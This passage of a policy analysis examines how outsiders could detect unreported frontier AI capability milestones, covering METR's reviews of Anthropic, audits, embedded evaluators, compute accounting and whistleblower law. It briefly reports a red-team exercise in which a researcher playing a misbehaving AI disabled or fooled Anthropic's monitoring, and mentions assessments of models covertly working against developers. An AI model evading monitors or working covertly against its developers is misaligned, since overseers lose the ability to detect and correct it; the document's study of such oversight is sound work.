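- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
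- METR needs good relationships with the companies, and says this affected how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant".

Letting companies leave silently most weakens the pilot as a way of catching underreporting, because a company with something to hide has the most reason to leave. METR's restraint about unflattering claims is easier to defend, since it was assessing a particular risk and not grading companies. But a weak sign that a company had reported a capability late could easily be both hard to prove and irrelevant to rogue deployments.

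The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final report. This was an improvement, because METR had needed OpenAI's approval to publish some of its earlier evaluations. METR said that no company had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### Checking Anthropic's account of automated research

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what an outsider can find in a company's records. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research.

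In May, METR reported that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in the survey as a "no". It also criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

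Only someone with the individual answers, not just the published summary, could have spotted the miscounted response. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's risk report relied substantially on such non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

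The second company-wide exercise went much further into Anthropic's records. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length, gives METR's summary of what it saw (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors). It included:

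- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- figures on training compute and on gains in efficiency
- staff numbers, and which advances Anthropic credited to whom
- staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents
- about 15 interviews on a wide but predefined range of subjects.

Anthropic withheld a small number of items that it considered too sensitive.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, it judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

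Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than the speed-up of 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR listed three of these as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October.

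Anthropic had already disclosed a Model 2 in its August risk report and called it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. If this was the same model, the public learned of it within about two months after its training ended. METR's report of 5 November covered Models 3 and 4 within a similar time, and neither disclosure depended on a launch.

The range of records also makes a hidden model less likely. To conceal a model stronger than Model 4, Anthropic would have had to keep it out of the test scores, compute figures, spending and interviews without leaving an inconsistency. Two Anthropic employees worked closely with METR and met it frequently, so they had many chances to reveal such a model by accident. But Anthropic supplied the records, and because METR was investigating the pace of progress, METR may not have looked for gaps the way an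 investigator who suspected a hidden model would have.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its research threshold

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, wrote that "it looks like" Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for automated research, a sustained doubling of pace due to AI. This was her own reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had reported no such doubling in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

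METR's central figures can support either view, depending on the period used for comparison. Suppose the pace is 1.9 times what it was in 2024 and 2025, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI's contribution alone would then bring the pace to:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the earlier rate

This is less than a doubling. If AI's share stayed at 80%, AI alone would account for a doubling once the total pace reached 2.25 times the earlier rate, which is well within METR's range.

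However, Anthropic's policy refers to the pace between 2018 and 2024, which was slower. On Epoch AI's index, the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A pace 1.9 times the later one would be 28.5 points a year, an increase of 13.5. AI's 80% share of that increase would be 10.8 points, which is more than 8, so by this comparison AI alone has more than doubled the earlier pace.

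The second calculation is rough because it applies Anthropic's speed-up to the whole industry's rate and combines two different indices. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. Still, the calculation shows that the choice of baseline could determine whether Anthropic reports a crossing, so Anthropic should publish its result for both periods.

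Staff opinions are less helpful. In informal polls, employees said on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expressed similar doubts about an earlier claim and gave a low-confidence guess that Mythos had sped up staff's work by the equivalent of about 1.55 times.

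METR's findings don't prove that Anthropic underreported a crossing in September. Model 4 may not have finished training by then, and Anthropic invited the investigation that produced the higher estimate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

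### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose the removal and say which findings depended on the missing material, but it couldn't publish that material. It acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could present its estimates, and its researchers disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

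McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. This is a stronger argument than commercial secrecy alone, and it probably applies to details of training methods. But the redactions leave one outside organisation as the only independent reader of the most important evidence.

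It would help if a government body with no stake in publication also read the full report and stated publicly whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions. This would be a check on both METR and Anthropic, and it would reveal nothing about Anthropic's methods.

### What an audit could establish

METR negotiated the terms of both exercises with the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more standard arrangement, in which independent auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditors would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, how it allocates computing power, and records of its safety decisions.

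The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The table's last column applies each level to the problem of a hidden stronger model.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status | What it could show about a hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly assesses a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI | Little, unless the company mentions the model |
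| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risk across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Records that contradict the company's account |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible | Stronger evidence that no such model exists |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | That the company isn't hiding one |

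Only an AAL-4 audit would fully solve the completeness problem, and nobody can yet carry one out. METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2. An AAL-2 audit can still make concealment much riskier, because the company doesn't know which records the auditor will compare.

Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to expire when those conditions change. They would combine periodic reviews, some continuous monitoring, and extra reviews after major changes. Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training within about four months of each other, so an annual audit could have missed all three for most of a year.

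An auditor that depends on the developer for its income may be reluctant to report bad news. The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. It would also prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit modelled on the body that oversees American financial auditors would supervise the auditors. Company boards, and in some cases regulators, could read the full reports, and the public could read redacted versions.

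Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate AI developers and would presumably get some of the new work. That is a reason to examine the proposed demand for auditors carefully, though few other people have enough experience to design the system. Another contributor, Dean Ball, earlier wrote a proposal with Daniel Kokotajlo that left the measuring to developers, without the check that audits would provide.

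### Illinois and California

State laws are starting to cover audits. Illinois will require frontier developers to be audited starting in 2028. California has two new laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The state's registry of auditors helps people identify qualified auditors and gives the state some influence over the profession, but a registered auditor can examine only what the terms of the audit allow.

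The scope of these audits will matter more than their frequency for detecting unreported milestones. An auditor who is asked only whether a company followed its framework could check the system card for each released model and find everything in order. The auditor could catch a late report if the audit also covered the dates of internal tests and a list of every model that staff had used. In California, an auditor could also compare the logs with the company's confidential summaries under SB 53.

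### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period and can follow a model's development as it happens. Two short exercises, each lasting three weeks, showed what this can add. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring systems with modest effort. According to METR, the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in a similar exercise at OpenAI, and METR announced the results in its *Updates* in October.

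On 12 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each pledged to give independent embedded evaluators employee-level access. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and its wording offers much less than employee-level access.

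Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting company whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's arrangement seems to conflict with that principle. Accenture may be more willing than a small nonprofit to supply many staff quickly, but it has more to lose if Anthropic dislikes its findings.

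Anthropic said that standards for access, reporting and funding were still unsettled, and that it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Self-funded evaluators avoid the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the developer, but few could afford to evaluate many companies. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who thinks evaluation needs "a viable business model".

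OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run, though a second assessment is under discussion |
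| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards its better attempts. METR will see saved versions of the model from different stages of the training run, the model's attempts during training, and OpenAI's monitoring records. This could show when a behaviour first appeared, which a test of the finished model can't show.

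The first phase covers alignment and safeguards, and none of the four is assessing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The completeness problem also remains, because METR depends on OpenAI to identify OpenAI's largest run. Transluce could test a powerful internal model and be unable to tell the public what it found.

Readers are more likely to learn that evidence is missing under Apollo's terms than under METR's pilot, which a company could leave without any public trace. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

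Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can speak only to certain staff, and aren't checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Nathan Calvin of Encode called METR's part extremely narrow. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also see the terms as a retreat from the pledge and say the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things.

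OpenAI says it worked out the procedures with the assessors to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and it describes the agreements as the first phase. This approach is reasonable for a pilot with unreleased models. The next phase will test the pledge better, particularly if OpenAI lets an assessor choose which models and records to examine.

### Comparing computing power with declared training runs

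Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so an auditor can look for signs of an undeclared model without having the model itself. The auditor can estimate how much computing the company's chips could have done and subtract the amount used by the training runs the company has declared.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. In practice, chips spend time waiting for data or for each other, so assume they achieve 40% of their maximum. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they would perform:

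100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If the company's declared training runs account for 2.2 × 10^26 operations, the remaining 0.9 × 10^26 needs an explanation. That is about 29% of the total, or the output of 29,000 chips running for the whole period. It is also just below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations for a model.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Total operations | Unexplained operations |
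|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips at 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 chips at 30% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 0.1 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 chips at 50% | 3.9 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 120,000 chips at 40% | 3.7 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

If the company says its chips achieved 30% utilisation, nearly the whole discrepancy disappears. The auditor therefore needs utilisation measured on the machines, not an estimate supplied afterwards. The last row shows the effect of another 20,000 rented chips that were missing from the company's list. Purchase records, cloud contracts and electricity bills can help reveal that omission because other companies hold copies.

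Even with perfect figures, unexplained computing power doesn't prove that a hidden model exists, because researchers run many small experiments that never become declared models, and the same chips may also answer customers' questions. If user traffic took up a quarter of the total, or about 0.8 × 10^26 operations, only 0.1 × 10^26 would remain to explain. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because a model in training also generates huge numbers of answers, which produces similar activity on the chips.

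A dishonest company could use these categories to disguise a training run. To detect this, the auditor could check a sample of individual jobs. A job labelled as an experiment should have a researcher, a purpose and results. Computing power assigned to user traffic should roughly match the company's billing records. An experiment that used 29,000 chips for three months would be hard to present as routine.

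Checking compute records works best for finding large new training runs. It would miss a company that crossed a threshold by giving an existing model better tools or training it a little further on dangerous material. It could also miss a run spread over several reporting periods, unless the auditor kept a running total of compute. The records could reveal that another model exists, but the auditor would still need to test it to learn what it could do.

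Anthropic has shown METR figures on training compute in many areas, which METR used to investigate what was causing the acceleration. Developers can therefore share this kind of information under suitable terms. An auditor could use similar figures to look for undeclared runs, if the audit's terms allowed it.

### Opening research records to the public

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, proposed a far more radical solution called "total research transparency". The public would be able to see almost all frontier AI research as it happened, including code, experiments and training runs. The proposal is part of a plan for the United States and China to regulate AI development jointly, with each able to verify what the other is doing.

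Companies would do their research in special data centres that log activity, with American and Chinese auditors watching. The models' weights and some of the training data would remain secret, but members of the public could ask for almost anything else in the records, and whatever one person obtained would be available to everyone. Members of the public could also buy computing time there and run experiments on partly trained models. Limiting outgoing data to roughly one megabyte a second would make it hard to smuggle out the weights.

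Outsiders could then look for signs of an unreported capability themselves, rather than guess which question to ask a company, as they usually must now. Competitors would have the expertise and the motive to point out a suspicious training run. To disguise one, a company would have to anticipate every analysis that anyone might try, which is harder than outwitting a small team of auditors.

The main drawback is that other developers could copy the research. The group very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, and 47% under a "filtered" version in which auditors inside the data centres publish redacted reports. By the same estimates, about 14% would leak even under a much stricter system that kept researchers from leaving with what they knew. Leaked methods could help a secret project outside the agreement, which is the only place where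 the public logs would provide no information.

The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. It also argues that companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if they had to share them. But it acknowledges that if companies couldn't keep their results private, they might avoid safety research that could embarrass them. Leading developers would also lose one of their main advantages over competitors, and governments would probably resist giving a rival so much information.

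McCandlish defends Anthropic's redactions by citing the same danger of helping others go faster, but he reaches the opposite conclusion, partly because the circumstances differ. Anthropic was deciding alone, with no agreement to stop competitors from using what it published, while the AI Futures Project assumes that regulators in both countries would limit how fast anyone could go. Without such limits, Anthropic's caution about training methods is easier to justify.

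Detecting a threshold crossing also requires much less than total transparency. The public needs to know that a model exists, what it can do and when the company found out, but not how to build it. Auditors with access to complete logs could establish and publish those facts. The filtered version would provide most of the benefit for this narrower purpose, though its estimated leakage is still high because researchers would carry ideas out with them.

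## Employees who report what a developer has not

A company that wanted to hide a capability milestone from its auditors would try to withhold the relevant records, but it would find it much harder to hide the result from the employees who ran the test. This makes employees the main check on deliberate concealment. They can know about a model the company has never mentioned, they don't need the company to invite them in, and they may be able to testify that managers had seen the score before deciding not to report it.

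Employees need to know more than the score to report a violation. If a model crosses a biology threshold on 1 February and goes into internal use the same week, an engineer who uses it to write software may never see the biology result. The tester who sees it may not know whether the company had to report it, or whether it already has, because the summaries of internal risk that California requires are confidential. A tester who concludes that the company broke a rule still needs a legally protected channel and a recipient with the power and expertise to act.

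The tester also has a lot to lose. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Many employees also depend on their employer for a visa, so if they are dismissed, they could lose the right to stay in the country while they pursue a claim.

### What SB 53 protects

California's whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in any industry who report a violation of the law to the government or to a manager, if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds new duties for AI developers, and any employee can report a breach of them. It also protects a smaller group of employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

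The first addition is more useful for unreported milestones. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, lists misleading statements about catastrophic risk, incomplete transparency reports and failures to follow the developer's own framework among the things any employee can now report. If a system card puts a model below the biology threshold and an employee knows the tests put it above, the employee can report a misleading statement. Protection requires only reasonable cause, so the employee should keep it even if the company later shows it interpreted the result in good faith.

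The smaller group is "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. A covered employee can report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

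A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count, even if it does that much harm.

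Covered employees can take these concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to the press. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) points out that a member of Congress may not count as a federal authority. Luskin and LawAI also criticise the lack of confidentiality for reports made outside the company. However, covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, which must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

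Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must update the employee each month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses each quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. But the law doesn't stop the company from trying to identify who made a report. LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel but reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation, so someone who honestly reports a hunch could lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

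An employee who sues for retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to what the company did to them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to issue the order. Successful plaintiffs can recover their legal fees.

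Luskin objects that SB 53 doesn't spell out damages or back pay and lets companies send disputes to arbitration. LawAI, however, expects a successful lawsuit to bring damages under existing law. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in under 11 minutes, so nearly all of the deterrence has to come from the prospect of a lawsuit.

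It can also be unclear which companies the law covers. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have trained a model with enough computing power to be covered. Anthropic keeps a framework for its legal duties anyway, but employees at a company that doesn't disclose its computing power may have to guess whether the law applies.

### The amendments of September 2025

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the protection to employees in safety roles. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among several changes made to address opponents' objections.

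Some early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the narrower scope threatened transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk was large enough to qualify.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly, and that his group took the companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and a spokesperson declined to say who had been involved.

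The Public Press overstates one criticism when it says SB 53 gives no protection before harm occurs, apparently because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. Those incidents determine who counts as a covered employee, and a covered employee can report a foreseeable catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. Wiener told the paper that he thought the protection applied before or after harm, and the law's text supports him. Rosenberg's objection is fairer, because the employee still has to judge whether a new kind of risk could injure more than 50 people, although they need only reasonable cause, a much lower standard than certainty.

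For detecting hidden milestones, losing protection for contractors probably matters more than protecting fewer employees. The general whistleblower law still protects an employee outside the safety team who reports a breach of SB 53. It does not protect a contractor who tests a model and reports that the result is missing from the system card, because it covers only employees. *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* (Borkenheim) describes the California Supreme Court ruling that confirmed this limit. SB 53 also does not protect the staff of outside evaluators from retaliation.

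Gandhi's argument about trade secrets is weak here, because a contractor who has seen the results already knows the secret, and protected reports can go only to the authorities or the company itself. His concern about unfair complaints is stronger, but it applies to employees too.

### The federal bill's lower bar

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the bill protects people who report that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill does not set a minimum number of deaths for such a danger or specify how the model must cause them. It also covers reports of violations of federal law and of security weaknesses that could let someone steal a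 model.

The federal bill would also protect former employees and independent contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Employers couldn't use a contract to waive these rights or force a dispute into arbitration.

The danger standard has protected federal employees for decades, and courts haven't required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). New York and Illinois protect private-sector employees in a similar way, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. A tester in New York may therefore already have better protection for reporting a danger than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

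The federal bill had not passed by 5 November 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent. The June draft of a separate House package, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower protections. The package was later split into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

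According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the defence bill could still carry technology measures in November, and Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Any measure that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

Part of the House package could also weaken the protection California employees have now, by replacing the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Employees can report a breach of SB 53 because it is law, so they would keep the same protection only if the federal rules contained equivalent duties.

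### When the crossing breaks no law

A developer can stay silent about a crossed threshold without breaking SB 53 if it keeps the model internal, follows its own framework and sends the state the required summaries. In that case, an employee who reports the crossing has to rely on the danger clauses. The table compares this with a misleading system card, and in its last three rows the company has broken no law.

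| What the employee reports | Covered employee under SB 53 | Other employee in California | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system card that misstates the biology result | Protected | Protected | Protected if the company also mishandled a substantial and specific danger |
| An internal model past the biology threshold, with weak safeguards | Protected if there is reasonable cause to see a catastrophic risk | Not protected | Probably protected |
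| The same model, well secured | Probably not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| An internal model past a threshold for speeding up AI research | Probably not protected | Not protected | Doubtful |

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone merely for revealing that a company has kept a milestone secret. Reports about the research threshold are the hardest to cover, because a model that doubles the pace of AI development doesn't fit any of SB 53's three kinds of catastrophe. Under the federal bill, an employee could argue that such a model endangers national security, but Bullock and Arnold expect that reports of highly speculative future harms would probably not qualify.

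An earlier version of SB 53 would have solved much of this problem. It required developers to disclose when their models exceeded capability thresholds, according to a bill analysis published by the California Legislature. Failing to disclose a crossing could then have been a violation in itself, and any employee could have reported it under the general law. Requiring developers to disclose crossings would therefore do more for these employees than widening the definition of who is covered.

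Bullock and Arnold describe a case in which much depends on the company's exact legal duty. A company finds in testing that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, then publicly misrepresents the test results. As of mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold considered it highly uncertain whether the company had broken any law.

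SB 53 helps the employee less than one might expect. The danger may not count as a catastrophic risk under the statute, because the damage is well below $1 billion and a person is directing the attacks. A false statement about the test results might then not count as a false statement about catastrophic risk. If the company's framework promised to test for hacking and act on the results, the employee would do better to report that the company had misrepresented its compliance with that framework. Under the federal bill, the employee could report the danger itself.

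Trade secret law creates another risk. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only when their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The test scores of an unreleased model could well be a trade secret. An employee who reports them as evidence of a danger that breaks no law may therefore be protected from dismissal but still be sued for the disclosure.

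Even a fully protected report may not result in any action. LawAI found that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. No federal agency has established jurisdiction over these risks. SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to reply to a covered employee, whereas the EU's whistleblowing directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months.

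The public might never hear about the report either. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law, though the Attorney General can pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the Attorney General must also publish anonymized yearly figures for lawmakers on these reports. A count of reports would show whether employees use the channel, but probably not which company crossed which threshold.

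### Tips and rewards in other industries

Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures are second-hand and fairly old, taken from a 2018 law review article. They also cover only detected fraud, and don't show how many of the whistleblowers would have come forward without legal protection.

Fraud may also be easier to report. An employee who sees a forged invoice knows it is forged, but a tester who sees a high biology score may have to argue about whether the model would give a novice "meaningful" help. The comparison supports giving staff a way to report, but the 40% figure is weak evidence of how many hidden crossings they would reveal.

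The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, goes further and pays for useful tips. Bullock and Arnold reported in mid-2025 that it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million. These totals show that large rewards and a regulator with strong powers can produce valuable information, but not how many people knew about wrongdoing and stayed quiet, or how much of the success was due to the money.

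SB 53 offers employees no reward for reporting, and copying the SEC's approach would be difficult with penalties as low as California's. If the state gave an employee 30% of any fine that followed from their report, they could receive at most $300,000 for one violation, about a year's equity for the median engineer at Anthropic. That would help with legal bills but would hardly compensate someone for losing their career in the industry.

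### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented attempt to silence AI employees came to light in May 2024. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, even if they used only public information. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee that signatories also couldn't tell anyone about the agreement.

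Daniel Kokotajlo, who later proposed with Dean Ball that developers announce capabilities as soon as they observe them, refused to sign OpenAI's agreement and put nearly $2 million at risk. After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

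The agreements didn't need to be enforceable to deter employees from speaking. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the US Government Accountability Office found that broad confidentiality agreements deter people who don't know they are unenforceable. The SEC therefore treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself, and one company paid an $18 million penalty for it. The federal AI bill would only make the agreement unenforceable, which helps an employee who has already spoken but does less for one who is still deciding whether to speak.

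SB 53 is stronger here because it bars developers from signing contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. A company could probably still ask departing staff not to criticise it in public, as long as those staff could go to the authorities. Neither law expressly stops a company from taking back equity. Sayidali and colleagues think Congress could fix this with one sentence.

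### Internal policies and cases since 2025

Most employees will probably try to solve a problem inside the company first. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had done so, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 campaign to make developers publish their whistleblowing policies. The initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, found that five of the six companies it examined had published no policy. The exception, OpenAI, had published its policy only after the dispute over its exit agreements. None of the major companies published the number or outcomes of the reports they had received.

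The initiative judged only whether the policies were public, so a company with no published policy might still treat its staff well. But employees it interviewed often didn't know, understand or trust their company's system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal, and these would be much harder to prove in court. SB 53 has since required covered developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but it doesn't require developers to publish their policies.

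There appears to be no public case since 2025 of an employee reporting a crossed threshold that a developer had concealed. In the nearest case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to these concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and the dispute wasn't about a capability milestone. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the dismissal still sends a message to her former colleagues, because almost nobody outside the company can prove whether it was retaliation.

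The lack of public cases is weak evidence that developers are hiding nothing, because a tester who used the Attorney General's hotline or persuaded a manager to correct a system card would leave no public trace.

### How many people know

A company can make a report less likely simply by telling fewer people. Suppose each informed employee independently has a 1% chance of reporting a hidden crossing. The chance that at least one of them does is:

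50 informed people: 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

10 informed people: 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

To get back to 39% with only ten people, each of them would have to be about five times as likely to report. Legal protection might achieve that for some employees, but an anonymous report from a group of ten is much easier to trace than one from a group of 50, and the company can choose the ten people it trusts most. Each person's chance of reporting could therefore fall below 1% as the group shrinks.

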